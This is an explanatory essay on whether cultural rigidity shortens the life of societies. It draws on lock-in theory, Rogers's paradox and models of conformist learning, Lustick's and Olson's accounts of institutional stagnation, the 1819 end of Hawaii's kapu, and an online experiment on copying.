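# Cultural Rigidity and the Long-Term Survival of Civilisations

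## What the question asks

Cultural rigidity is a society's inability or refusal to change a norm or an institution when conditions change. Writers on collapse, cultural evolution and the far future disagree about whether it shortens a society's life. Some hold that a society which cannot revise its customs will eventually meet conditions they do not suit. Others hold that customs keep a society going because people keep them even when they are inconvenient. The disagreement matters for any plan to keep something unchanged for a very long time, whether a ban on a class of weapons, a list of rights or the observance of a religion.

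In an extreme thought experiment, a civilisation has lasted for millions of years and has a law against tolerating any new rival species. The law has no exceptions and no amendment procedure. It may be the reason the civilisation has lasted, since a rival is easiest to stop while it is young and weak. But if a species appears that is already stronger, the law could destroy the civilisation by requiring a war it will lose and ruling out a treaty that might have saved it.

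In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give reasons for taking both possibilities seriously. They examine whether artificial general intelligence (AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would make near-permanent institutions feasible. They argue that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could keep that dominance by stopping everyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, founding an institution of similar strength or settling empty parts of space. The main exception they allow is an alien civilisation that is already more powerful when they first meet.

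The economist Robin Hanson has come closest to describing the case itself. In a post on his blog Overcoming Bias about what could explain UFOs if they were alien craft, he imagines an ancient civilisation whose single government bans independent colonies because they could grow into rivals and escape its regulations. The ban helps keep the government stable for millions of years. Hanson also expects such a government to "rot": new agencies and rules pile up on old ones, and no competitor exists to replace what has stopped working or to disprove officials who insist that they are still flexible. A related post, *Do Foo Fighters Show Our Snafu Fubar Future*, adds that settling other stars takes so many resources at first that the ban needs hardly any enforcement, and by the time star travel becomes practical, the policy has had ages to become entrenched. Hanson offers this as the best story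 he can construct, not as a probable one, so it illustrates the danger but isn't evidence for it.

### Population, order and values

"The society survived" can mean that its population lived on, that its political order did (the offices, laws and lines of authority), or that its values did (what people held sacred, forbidden or worth pursuing). In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) sorts the permanent losses humanity could suffer along similar lines: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia in which civilisation continues but has little or no value. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described humanity foraging forever after an unrecoverable collapse, a case in which the population survives without its political order.

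A society can keep its values and still turn out badly. *What is lock-in*, a survey of definitions for the group Formation Research, sets out three kinds of dystopia that Ord distinguishes. In the first, nobody wants the world they live in but nobody can coordinate a way out. In the second, a small group forces that world on everyone else. In the third, people want the world they have but are mistaken, and the problem is the values they have kept.

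In Hawaii in 1819, the official religion ended while the monarchy and the people survived. The kapu was a system of sacred prohibitions, and one part of it, the ʻaikapu, kept women from eating with men and from eating foods such as pork, bananas and coconuts. A woman caught eating forbidden food faced death, according to the Hawaiian historian Malo, quoted on the history site Images of Old Hawaiʻi. When King Kamehameha I died in 1819, his widow Keōpūolani, a chief of the highest rank, ate coconuts and ate with the men, and the new king, her son Liholiho, did not restore the ban. The National Park Service's *Liholiho (Kamehameha II)* records that he abruptly ended both the kapu and the ritual system. He remained king, and in 1820 he admitted the first Protestant missionaries from New England. The Hawaiian people also survived, although epidemics were killing many of them. According to the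 Punahou Bulletin's *Ending the Kapu*, the epidemics were also casting doubt on the sacred authority of chiefs and priests who could not stop the disease.

Which kind of survival matters most depends on the question. William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any individual or regime. He includes values that specify how they should themselves be revised. The number of years a dynasty or constitution lasted measures the survival of the political order, and doesn't show what happened to the other two.

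### Strict, rigid and brittle

A rule is strict if, while it is in force, its penalties are heavy and its exceptions few. It is rigid if people cannot or will not change it. The ʻaikapu was about as strict as a rule can be, yet it lapsed regularly. During the mourning for a much-loved ruling chief, women entered the temples and ate the forbidden foods without penalty, and afterwards the new ruler imposed a new tabu like the old one. Each new ruler therefore had to renew the prohibition, much as legislators have to vote again on a law that expires. Custom strongly favoured renewal, since the Punahou Bulletin describes reinstatement as the next king's duty. But Liholiho could end the ban by not reinstating it, so it was not rigid in the sense used here.

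Rules can be hard to change even when people don't feel strongly about them. Hardly anyone considers driving on the right sacred, but no driver can safely switch sides alone. *Parallels and promising directions in the study of genetic, cultural, and moral evolution* (Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir, 2018) gives the example of Sweden, where everyone switched sides at once in 1967. Rigidity can therefore come from the difficulty of acting together as well as from conviction.

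The law against rival species is an absolute prohibition, meaning that it allows no exceptions and contains no procedure for its own revision. Such a law does not by itself make a society rigid, because people may reinterpret it, ignore it or overthrow whoever enforces it. A society may also deliberately close off most kinds of change and leave a few open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It therefore makes little sense to call a society rigid without saying which pressures fail to change it.

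It also matters whether the fixed thing is an end or a means. A people determined never to go hungry can change crops whenever they need to, but if they instead insist on growing one particular crop, it may stop feeding them. The law against rivals looks like a means to safety, but a civilisation that has obeyed it for a million years may no longer see it that way.

Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir use an invented example of two rivers to describe how a means can turn into an end. Families live along each river, and those upstream can divert the water from those below. Downstream families send gifts to their upstream neighbours on River A and keep up a credible threat of violence on River B. Both arrangements keep the water flowing, and both are equilibria, since almost every family has someone above it and someone below it. The founders arrived at their method by trial, watching the water level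 and copying neighbours who had plenty. Their children inherit a river that already flows, so they never go thirsty for lack of gifts or threats. They learn instead that their parents scold them for breaking the custom. After some generations, friendliness on River A and belligerence on River B have become marks of good character, and people apply them to matters unrelated to water.

It is hard to keep a goal fixed while changing the means, because changing the means requires learning, and learning can disturb the goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise this worry about AI systems whose values might consist of many heuristics and habits of thought, as human values seem to. The most drastic remedy they consider is for an institution to halt technological progress, so that no new situation puts its values in doubt. But this could prevent the institution from leaving Earth before the planet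 becomes uninhabitable.

A society is brittle if it performs well under familiar conditions and fails badly under new ones. A rigid society is not necessarily brittle, because its fixed norms may happen to suit a wide range of conditions. A society willing to change can still be brittle if its reforms take longer than the crisis does. Brittleness is hard to detect in advance, because both brittle and robust societies would be expected to have long runs of success under familiar conditions.

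### Lock-in

The everyday idea of lock-in is a state that nobody can get out of. Ord defines it similarly, as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman decline to use this definition because it depends on whose options count. Suppose that a group of rulers could repeal a law at any time but never will, because they have designed themselves and their successors to dislike the idea. It is unclear whether that law is almost impossible to change. MacAskill regards such rulers as one of the central cases the concept should cover.

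Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by uncertainty instead. An important feature of humanity's long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

- Before that time, it is notably uncertain how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

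A war is a lock-in event if, before it, ten ideologies each have a 10 per cent chance of dominating the far future and, after it, one of them has a 95 per cent chance. These are the probabilities that would be assigned by an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and knows far more than any human, but who still treats things like the weather as random. The three writers worry most about global value lock-in, in which powerful actors might at first come to hold many different values, but later all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They include lock-in that eventually ends, provided it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

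MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but notes that it sets no exact threshold for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction. Its originators concede that it also fails to distinguish a rash decision to make a first guess permanent from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument and is merely unlikely to change its mind.

Other writers define lock-in by persistence alone. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* uses the word for key features of society, such as who holds power or which religions dominate, staying in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. *What is lock-in* uses a looser definition that requires only stability for a long time, so the Great Wall of China qualifies. Under the definition by uncertainty, human extinction is a lock-in event. So is the departure of many independent groups of settlers into space in different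 directions, if that makes coordination among them permanently infeasible. The settlers' societies might keep changing forever, and they need not have any rigid norms.

A society that cannot change its norms already comes close to being locked in under Ord's definition, at least as far as its own members are concerned. Under the definition by uncertainty, rigidity may cause lock-in, depending on how long rigid societies last. If they last, adopting a rigid rule narrows the future to worlds that contain the rule, but if they tend to break, it narrows the future much less, or narrows it towards an outcome that nobody chose, such as extinction. For example, the civilisation with the law against rivals looks locked in if only its members count, because none of them can repeal the law. But a stronger species might arrive and end the law within a year, and while that remains a serious possibility,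 the long-run outcome is still open.

### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that rigid societies fail when conditions change. The physicist David Deutsch holds a version of it. According to Times Higher Education's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he contrasts open societies such as Athens, where criticism and innovation flourish, with closed ones that suppress change, such as Sparta and Easter Island. In this account, closed societies lack a way to find and correct mistakes. *Position* (2026), a paper on the values that AI systems should support, similarly summarises comparative research on collapse as showing that a shock becomes a catastrophe when a society's values and institutions steer people into harmful responses. For instance, distrust and favouritism can be sensible for each person living under a corrupt order, but once people have absorbed them, innovation becomes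 risky and it becomes hard for people to escape that order together.

If this hypothesis is right, rigid societies should do as well as others, or better, while conditions are stable, and their failures should cluster after lasting changes in climate, technology or neighbours. Societies that faced the same change and altered their customs should have survived more often. There should also be signs that people refused a workable alternative, since we can learn little about rigidity from a society that nothing could have saved.

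In a text on the website of the National Space Society, an American group that promotes space settlement, the writer objects that in a species with many cultures, some would happen to suit the new conditions already, and the others could copy them. The writer doubts that people would perish with their old ways, because "such stolid inflexibility would hardly mark a species as intelligent". This objection holds only if people see the danger in time and there are other cultures left to copy. It also requires whole societies to have the good sense of their most alert members, which is a lot to assume.

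The rival hypothesis is that societies which change easily lose what sustained them. The two rivers suggest one reason this might happen. People who inherit a custom often do not know what it was for, so a custom that looks pointless may still serve its purpose, and they may find out only when the water stops. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir suggest that "sticky" norms, which people enforce through sanctions and guilt, delay a society's response to rapid environmental change but might also keep it robust against temporary threats from rivals or natural disasters. They test neither suggestion. A society that changes easily may also lose its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that some kinds of stability may be crucial to the long-term survival of humane values or liberal democracy.

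On this view, societies that readily drop their norms should collapse more often under temporary shocks. Societies that abandon a norm should decline afterwards, while neighbours that kept it hold up under the same conditions. Communities with demanding, stable rules should outlast looser ones. Where only values are at stake, there may be no collapse to find, because the population and the state can prosper while the things their ancestors cared about disappear.

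The hypotheses can both be true, since one is mainly about lasting changes and the other largely about temporary ones. It is a mistake for a village to abandon its irrigation customs in a three-year drought, or to keep them while the region dries out permanently, but in the first year the villagers can't tell which kind of drought they face. To test the hypotheses against each other, researchers also have to judge how rigid a society was without looking at how it ended. Otherwise they will see every society that collapsed as rigid and every survivor as flexible. The answer may also depend on what counts as survival. The events of 1819 in Hawaii can be called a successful adaptation if survival means that of the kingdom, but a loss if it means that of the religion.

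## Why rigid societies might fail: models of copying and of institutions

If rigid societies fail when conditions change, something must keep their members following customs that no longer work. One possible reason is that people copy. The children on the two rivers gave gifts or made threats because their parents did, so they didn't have to work out what either custom was for. Since the 1980s, anthropologists and biologists have built mathematical models of the trade-off between copying others and learning for oneself. In some of these models, a population of copiers keeps behaving in ways that no longer suit its environment and dies out. Political scientists have studied a different case, in which people know that an institution has stopped working and still fail to replace it.

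### Rogers's model

The anthropologist Alan Rogers set out the basic model in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). He imagined a species whose members have to match their behaviour to an environment that sometimes changes. Some use individual learning, which means finding out for themselves what works now. This takes time or energy, or puts them in danger. Others use social learning, which means copying someone from the previous generation. This is easier and safer but may leave them with out-of-date behaviour. Rogers compares this to the diet of rats, where a rat that tries unfamiliar foods will sometimes poison itself, while one that copies an elder's diet is safer but can't make use of new foods.

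The algebra is simplest if every change makes all earlier behaviour wrong, as it does in *Model 18*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution. (Rogers's own version has only two possible environments, so an out-of-date copier is still right half the time, but the share of copiers comes out the same.) The model needs five quantities:

- *u* is the probability that the environment changes from one generation to the next.
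- Being right pays 1, and being wrong pays nothing.
- *c* is the cost of individual learning. Individual learners are always right, so each of them ends up with 1 − *c*.
- *p* is the share of the population that copies.
- *q* is the probability that a copier is right. Copying is free, so *q* is also a copier's average payoff.

A copier is right only if the environment has not changed since the previous generation, which has probability 1 − *u*, and the person copied was right. That person was an individual learner with probability 1 − *p*, and therefore certainly right, or another copier with probability *p*, and therefore right with probability *q*. Putting these together gives

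*q* = (1 − *u*)[(1 − *p*) + *pq*].

When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is an individual learner, and *q* is close to 1 − *u*. As long as changes are less likely than individual learning is costly (*u* is smaller than *c*), copiers do better than individual learners. They leave more offspring, who inherit their way of learning, and *p* rises. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old, and *q* falls. The population settles where neither way of learning does better, at *q* = 1 − *c*. Substituting this into the equation gives the share of copiers:

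*p* = (*c* − *u*) / [*c*(1 − *u*)].

Suppose the penalty for individual learning is 0.3. The table compares an environment that changes once in 10 generations on average with one that changes once in 100.

| | *u* = 0.1 | *u* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of copiers | 74% | 98% |
| Share who are right just after a change | 26% | 2% |
| Generations of calm before more than half the copiers are right again | 3 | 30 |
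| Share who are right, averaged over the long run | 78% | 71% |

Just after a change, only the individual learners behave correctly, because the copiers learned from people who had learned under the old conditions. Individual learners make up 2 per cent of a population used to stable conditions, compared with 26 per cent of one used to more frequent change. The population used to stability also recovers far more slowly, because the new behaviour spreads from its few individual learners. If *p* is the proportion of copiers in the population, the share of copiers who have the new behaviour after *n* generations without another change is 1 − *p*ⁿ. With 2 per cent individual learners, that share is only about 45 per cent after 30 generations, or 750 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

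In the calmer population, copiers do as well on average as individual learners, so no one would gain by switching. Yet the population as a whole is unprepared for change, and it becomes less prepared because experimenting is rarely worthwhile when conditions rarely change.

In the last row of the table, people in the calmer environment are right slightly less often, even though they have less change to keep up with. Rogers found the same relationship using a correlation between behaviour and environment, and concluded that behaviour should not match conditions closely where most learning is social. He calculated that for 90 per cent of a population to copy while that correlation stays at 0.9, the environment would have to stay the same for 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

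### Rogers's paradox

In both columns of the table the average payoff is 0.7. A population with no copiers would also average 0.7, since every member would learn the right behaviour, and learning it reduces the payoff from 1 by 0.3. Copying spreads because copiers avoid most or all of that reduction, but it keeps spreading until losses from out-of-date behaviour cancel the advantage. This result is now known as Rogers's paradox, because people usually regard culture as the reason our species has done so well. *Model 18* compares copiers to birds that follow other birds to food and eat without adding to what the flock finds.

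*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to the model and again finds that average fitness ends up the same as with individual learning alone. In these simulations, anyone could consult the system without a fitness penalty, and its knowledge was updated at every step to match the population average.

Rogers listed four things his model left out, any of which might make culture beneficial: a tendency to copy successful individuals, a bias towards learning useful behaviour, improvement on what is copied, and the ability to choose how to learn according to the quality of the available information. The last matters most for rigidity. In a later extension that *Model 18* reproduces, "critical" learners copy first and experiment only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. They almost take over the simulated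 population, and their average payoff never falls below that of individual learners. Copying spares them the effort of experimenting until conditions change and they notice that the copied behaviour no longer works.

Critical learners therefore seem to solve the problem, but only because they can tell when a custom has failed. That is realistic for a fishing method that stops catching fish, but much less so for a custom whose purpose everyone has forgotten, or one that guards against a danger that comes once in several centuries. A family on River A can't tell from the state of the river whether its gifts are still necessary unless it stops giving them.

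### Conformist transmission

Rogers's copiers choose whom to copy at random, so copying alone does not make a common behaviour any more common. Under conformist transmission, people adopt the majority's behaviour more often than they would by copying someone at random. *Social learning may lead to population level conformity* describes the standard example, a learner who observes three people and does what most of them do. If 60 per cent of the population has a certain custom, a random copier adopts it with probability 0.60 and this learner with probability 0.65. This small difference builds up over generations. In the simulations in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, even a weak conformist bias eventually led the whole population to adopt whichever custom was more common at the start.

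Conformity favours common behaviour over rare behaviour. If 1 person in 100 has discovered something useful, a learner who copies someone at random picks it up with probability 1 in 100. A learner who copies the majority of three people picks it up only if at least two of them are discoverers, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. A more useful discovery would not improve those odds, because this learner considers only how many people do something.

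Suppose that the copiers in the table's calm population each follow the majority of three people, and everything else stays the same. After a change, the 2 per cent who learn individually adopt the right behaviour in every generation, but it stalls at about 2.5 per cent of the population. With 26 per cent individual learners, the new behaviour reaches half the population within two generations and eventually reaches everyone. The new behaviour always takes over if individual learners make up more than one ninth of the population (about 11 per cent), and stalls if they make up less.

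Kandler and Laland (2013), in *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists*, found a similar pattern in a richer model, with 15 competing versions of a custom and an environment that varies from place to place as well as over time. Where the environment changed quickly, the best-adapted populations combined a strong conformist bias with a relatively large share of individual learners. Populations with many conformists were well adapted only if the conformists' bias was weak. Conformity can therefore help a population adapt, by quickly spreading a good solution once enough people have found it.

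People usually have some idea of whether a new practice works. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which people weigh a practice's popularity against its visible benefits. When they favour popular practices disproportionately, a new practice spreads only if its advantage exceeds a threshold called a utility barrier. The barrier rises with the strength of the bias and falls when the benefits are easier to see. Small improvements disappear, so the population changes little for a long time, then changes abruptly when somebody invents something much better. Progress was fastest when the bias was only slightly above random copying, and it stopped when the bias was severe. A society that copies this way could look rigid for centuries without having any rule against change.

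### Collapse after a long calm

In Rogers's model the population never dies out. The environment is equally likely to change in every generation, and as long as it changes at all, some individual learners always remain. In 2009 Hal Whitehead of Dalhousie University and Peter Richerson of the University of California, Davis, published a model without either safeguard.

Their model is individual-based, meaning that it tracks each simulated individual rather than calculating population shares from an equation. Ways of learning become more common when the individuals who use them leave more offspring, and can vanish when they leave fewer. The whole population can also die out.

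Whitehead and Richerson also changed how the environment varies in their model. Under "white noise", variation is equally large over short and long periods. Under "red noise", most of it comes from large, rare swings. In Whitehead's earlier *Learning, climate and the evolution of cultural capacity*, white noise favoured individual learning and red noise favoured social learning. According to *Conformists may kill civilizations*, Dan Jones's Nature News report on the 2009 model, Whitehead and Richerson consider red noise characteristic of many historical records.

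The route to collapse begins in a calm period, when conditions hardly change. Individual learners spend effort on finding information that copiers get without it, so they leave fewer offspring. In Rogers's formula, setting *u* to zero makes the share of copiers 100 per cent, and natural selection during a long calm works as if *u* were zero, because a future change has no effect on who reproduces now. Individual learners may disappear entirely. Behaviour then no longer follows the environment, although this does little harm while the environment stays the same. In Dalhousie University's *Conformity kills* (2010), Whitehead says of people's surroundings at this stage, "No one is paying attention to them." When a large swing finally comes, nearly everyone's behaviour is wrong and few people, if any, are looking for something better. Fitness falls, the population shrinks, and it may die out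 before individual learning can become common again.

Whitehead and Richerson varied the settings of the model to see what made it less likely that copying would take over completely. It was less likely when:

- individual learning was cheaper;
- the environment varied more, or less of its variation came from slow, large swings;
- the population was larger;
- copying was not conformist;
- people learned from their parents and not from the population at large.

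Once copying had taken over, extinction was likely unless people preferred to copy successful individuals. The effect of a more variable environment implies that frequent small shocks protect a population by keeping individual learning worthwhile. A society that shields its members from every minor disturbance might therefore become brittle, though the model includes nothing like a government that does this.

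Whitehead, quoted by Jones, advises promoting individual learning and innovation over conformity, and learning from people who have shown that they can live with current conditions. Simulations in *Meta-control of social learning strategies* (2021) suggest a limit to the second part of this advice. Copying successful individuals worked very well when uncertainty was low, and these copiers adapted rapidly after a reversal in what was rewarded. When uncertainty was high, success was harder to learn from because much of it was luck, so the copiers lost their advantage and individual learners became dominant.

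In simulations, copying can drive a population extinct even without red noise or conformity. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, placed 6,400 individuals on a grid, where copiers learned from one of their eight neighbours and offspring replaced a neighbour of their parent. A copier living next to an individual learner does better than anyone, because it gets recent information without the fitness penalty of learning individually. Clusters of copiers therefore keep expanding at their edges, even though the copiers in the middle have badly outdated information. When the penalty for individual learning was high, copying could take over almost completely while leaving the average individual worse off than in a population without copying. In a version where survival depended on fitness, the population shrank, and under strong selection it died out. Critical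 learners mostly prevented this. When the simulations included them, along with learners who experiment first and copy only if that fails, pure copying usually failed to spread.

Two later models make copying look less dangerous. In Le's *The forces at hand* (2026), individuals inherit some traits in finished form and have to learn the rest by trial and error. Seeing what others do improves their guesses. Without this help, populations in a changing environment "collapsed", meaning that nobody performed the right behaviour any longer, not that anyone died. Information from others kept the disadvantage of having to learn small enough for individuals to remain learners. The result probably differs from Whitehead and Richerson's because Le's learners treat what they copy as a hint and keep testing, whereas pure copiers adopt it unchanged.

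In *Memory, innovation and vertical learning*, Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler (2025) simulated individuals who could remember many behaviours at once, in an environment that switched between two states, such as wet and dry. In one version of the model, children inherited everything their parents knew, so a population could retain methods suited to drought after everyone who had lived through one had died. This inheritance helped most when the environment changed at an intermediate rate, and was especially valuable when useful innovations were hard to make. A custom with no present use may therefore help when earlier conditions return, which supports the rival hypothesis that societies lose something when they change too easily. However, such customs only help with conditions that people have met before, and in stable environments the simulated populations evolved to forget more.

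Luke Rendell, the biologist who led the grid study, told Jones that conformity could plausibly play a role in collapse. He thought that people who doubt humans would "copy themselves to extinction" may overestimate human abilities, since most people care mainly about how they are doing now. But he warned that researchers lacked data on how people actually learn, so they could not test the models or judge their relevance to history. Experimenters have since tested some of the predictions on people. Jones's article mentions the Maya and the Norse settlers of Greenland as possible cases, but the model was not built from records of either society, so these examples illustrate the mechanism but do not confirm it.

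### Institutions stuck on a local maximum

Models of copying suit techniques that one person can adopt alone, such as planting a better crop. Rogers warned that his model was "probably a poor guide to the evolutionary dynamics of social behavior", because the success of social behaviour usually depends on what others are doing. Laws and political systems are extreme examples, since nobody can adopt a new constitution alone. According to Reason's *Conformity Kills*, Whitehead and Richerson speculated that conformists might come to dominate political systems and prevent other people from adapting in time. But their model does not include politics, and it can't explain why an institution persists when almost everyone agrees that it is failing.

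In *Institutional Rigidity and Evolutionary Theory* (2011), the political scientist Ian Lustick applies the fitness landscape, an idea from evolutionary biology, to institutional rigidity. The landscape can be pictured as a checkerboard on which each square stands for one possible form of an institution, and neighbouring squares differ only slightly. The height of the column on each square shows how well that form works. An institution that changes only by small steps, each of which must bring an immediate improvement, will climb until all the neighbouring columns are lower than its own. It has then reached a local maximum. An institution on a column of height 6, surrounded by columns of height 5, will stay there even if a column of height 9 stands several squares away, because every route to the higher column begins with a step down.

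The landscape can also change with circumstances. The highest peak may sink while others rise, and a valley may open between them. An institution can therefore get stuck because it adapted well to earlier conditions.

Unlike natural selection, people can plan for a distant peak, so Lustick has to explain why they don't move towards it. He argues that ideas also compete within an organisation. Memos that propose large short-term sacrifices for long-term gains tend to lose to memos that warn of immediate pain and play down the future. The organisation then behaves as if it were short-sighted, even if many of its members are not.

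Lustick's main example is Japan. Between 1960 and 1980 its income per person grew at nearly two and a half times the American rate, under a system in which ministries, banks and large companies worked closely together. When property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, banks took on immense losses to keep large firms from failing. Letting them fail would have meant mass unemployment in a country that relied on companies for job security and had no welfare state to support people who lost their jobs. Lustick draws on the political scientist Jennifer Amyx, who asked in a 2004 book why the authorities had still not restored the banks to health thirteen years after the crisis began. The experts understood the problem and wanted to solve it, but reform risked causing more pain in the short run than continued stagnation.

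The banks did eventually reform. Between 2002 and 2005 the Japanese government pressed the largest of them to halve their share of bad loans, although economic stagnation outlasted the clean-up. Lustick's account allows for such escapes. He names three ways off a local maximum: a change in circumstances that fills in the valley, leaders willing to accept serious political damage, or a devastating shock. But the account is difficult to test because Lustick gives no way of measuring the valley beforehand. Any failure to reform can be explained by a valley that was too deep, and any reform by one of the three escapes.

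His other main example is the French Fourth Republic, the parliamentary regime that governed France from 1946 to 1958. By the 1950s most French people could see that it worked badly, but the parties and leaders who ran it had learned to succeed under its rules and could not reform it. Charles de Gaulle withdrew, waited, and used the crisis over Algeria to replace the whole constitution with that of the Fifth Republic. Lustick concludes that France could move from one republic to the other only through revolution, not gradually. In this case rigidity was fatal to the constitution but not to French society, since both the population and the state survived.

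### Vested interests

The Fourth Republic also fits a simpler explanation, that the people with the power to change it benefited from it. Lustick accepts that vested interests and actors with vetoes can block reform without any local maximum. Three of the scientists who commented on his essay thought he gave too little weight to such conflicts of interest. Daniel Nettle offered the example of a country that would be better governed by a smaller political class. Every politician might agree, but a leader who cut the number of posts would lose allies and perhaps power. Hanna Kokko pointed out that a society could reach the highest peak available to self-interested individuals and still be worse off than if its members had cooperated. David Sloan Wilson added that an institution can work badly because groups inside it pursue advantage over one another at its expense.

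The economist Mancur Olson had already built a theory of national decline around vested interests in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). The theory relies on small groups organising more easily than large ones. Suppose that a regulation costs each of a million people $1 a year and gives ten companies $90,000 each. The citizens lose $1 million in total and the companies gain $900,000, so the country would be better off without the regulation. But the companies will organise to keep it because each has $90,000 a year to defend, while no citizen will spend an afternoon campaigning to save $1.

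Organising even a small group takes time, so Olson expected stable societies to accumulate interest groups. Each defends its own share of income, and together they slow the adoption of new technology and the movement of workers and money to where they would be more useful. War or revolution can destroy these groups. Olson used this to explain why West Germany and Japan grew quickly after 1945, when defeat and occupation had broken up many of their interest groups, while Britain, whose groups had survived, grew more slowly. He made an exception for organisations that represent a large part of society, such as a union covering most of a country's workers. Their members bear much of the cost of any damage to the economy, so they have a reason to limit it.

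Olson and Lustick would give governments different advice. If a society is stuck at a local maximum, as in Lustick's account, reform makes the whole country poorer before it makes it richer, so the government needs a way to support people through the bad years, such as borrowing. If vested interests are to blame, as in Olson's account, reform could benefit the country at once, and it should be enough to compensate the minority that expects to lose, or to break its power. Evidence that reform follows quickly once a government compensates the losers would favour Olson's explanation. Japan's banks are hard to assign to either explanation, because writing off bad loans threatened both ordinary workers and the well-connected firms that owed the money.

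Lustick mentions that an institution may also fail to change because it serves an important function that nobody has noticed. An outside observer may be unable to distinguish such an institution from one at a local maximum, since both resist change and look worse than the alternatives.

### From possible to common

These models show that certain mechanisms are possible. Whitehead and Richerson's simulated population dies out although none of its members is foolish or fanatical, so a species need not be stupid to perish with its old ways. Olson's example shows that a harmful rule can persist even if everybody understands it. Long periods of calm are dangerous in both accounts, because they remove the people who look for alternatives in Whitehead and Richerson's model and add people who block alternatives in Olson's.

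No model can show how often either mechanism has destroyed a real society, because the result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In the worked example, a new behaviour took over or stalled depending on whether individual learners made up more than a ninth of the population. No historian can say what that share was in any past society. Kandler and Laland note that researchers often can't observe learning strategies directly. They propose inferring them from records of how customs rose and fell, by running a model under many different settings and keeping the settings that reproduce the record.

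Modellers also disagree about basic predictions. Kandler and Laland describe one influential model in which natural selection favours conformity when the environment changes slowly, and three others in which individuals rely more on conformity when it changes fast. The disagreement comes partly from technical choices, such as whether each individual can mix the two kinds of learning or must stick to one. Historians could therefore cite one of these models to explain a very conformist society in a stable environment, and another to explain one in an unstable environment.

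## Experiments and surveys on tradition

Since Whitehead and Richerson published their model, experimenters have put real people into simulated populations, and economists and psychologists have compared attitudes to tradition and rules across dozens of countries. These studies test assumptions behind the arguments about rigidity, but none follows a society until it fails. One of these assumptions is that people follow a majority even when they know that conditions may have changed.

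### Copying in a changing environment

For *The experimental evolution of human culture* (2022), Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths recruited 4,800 Americans online in the autumn of 2015 to make the decisions in a computer simulation. Participants had to say whether a display of 80 dots contained more blue dots or more yellow ones. The correct answer depended on the state of a simulated environment, which switched from one colour to the other every 10 generations. The simulation had 180 populations, each with 40 members per generation and lasting 40 generations. Each participant made one decision in each of several populations and never found out whether their decisions were right.

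As in Rogers's model, members of a population inherited either individual or social learning, and those who did better left more offspring. Individual learners saw the dots for one second, long enough to be right more than 95 per cent of the time, but looking reduced their fitness. Copiers saw only what earlier participants had chosen. The researchers tried five versions of this social information. In two of them, copiers could also pay a small part of their earnings to see the dots.

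| What copiers saw | Right just after a switch | Right one generation later | Right nine generations after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's choice | 29% | 51% | 70% |
| A whole generation's choices | 11% | 18% | 90% |
| Three generations' choices | 11% | 15% | 89% |
| A whole generation's choices, with the option to pay | 19% | 44% | 93% |
| Three generations' choices, with the option to pay | 21% | 34% | 93% |

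In calm periods, copiers who saw a whole generation's choices did much better than those who saw one person's, because a majority of 40 people is seldom wrong. Just after a switch, they did much worse. The previous generation had chosen under the old conditions, so these copiers saw a large majority for the old colour, and nearly all of them followed it. Copiers who saw a single choice had a fair chance of seeing one that had been a mistake before the switch but was now correct.

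Participants who saw a whole generation's choices were highly conformist, although the researchers had told them that the environment could change. Those who saw one person's choice coped better with a change, even though they had no such warning. Over the two generations after a change, the share of members who inherited social learning fell by 16 percentage points where copiers saw one choice, and by 46 points where they saw a whole generation's.

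Conformity delayed the recovery and then sped it up. Among copiers who saw one generation's choices, the share who were right rose by only 7 percentage points in the first generation after a switch, but by 50 in the next, once the new colour had enough supporters, as Kandler and Laland's model would suggest. Copiers who saw three generations' choices recovered more slowly, because they gave choices from three generations back almost as much weight as the latest ones. About 31 per cent of them were right when 68 per cent of the others were. Morgan and colleagues call this cultural inertia, and suggest that old people could have a similar effect by passing on outdated knowledge.

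### Checking and contradicting

Copiers who could pay to see the dots resembled the critical learners of the earlier models, who copy first and experiment only if the copied behaviour fails. But participants got no feedback, so their only warning that a choice had failed was disagreement among the people they were copying. In the first generation after a switch, when the previous generation still largely agreed, a typical participant paid only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. By the next generation, individual learners had begun to choose the new colour and the majority had shrunk. The typical rate of paying then rose to 15 per cent among participants who saw one generation's choices, and fell back within two generations.

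The option to pay reduced the damage from a switch, after which the share of members with social learning fell by about 35 points instead of 46. The table leaves out copiers who paid, so its higher figures are not simply the accuracy of people who had looked at the dots. However, about 40 per cent of participants never paid and 10 per cent paid most of the time, so a few people did much of the checking. The checking also depended on individual learners, who were the first to disagree. In Whitehead and Richerson's population, there may be no individual learners left after a long calm, and critical learners who rely on disagreement would then get no warning.

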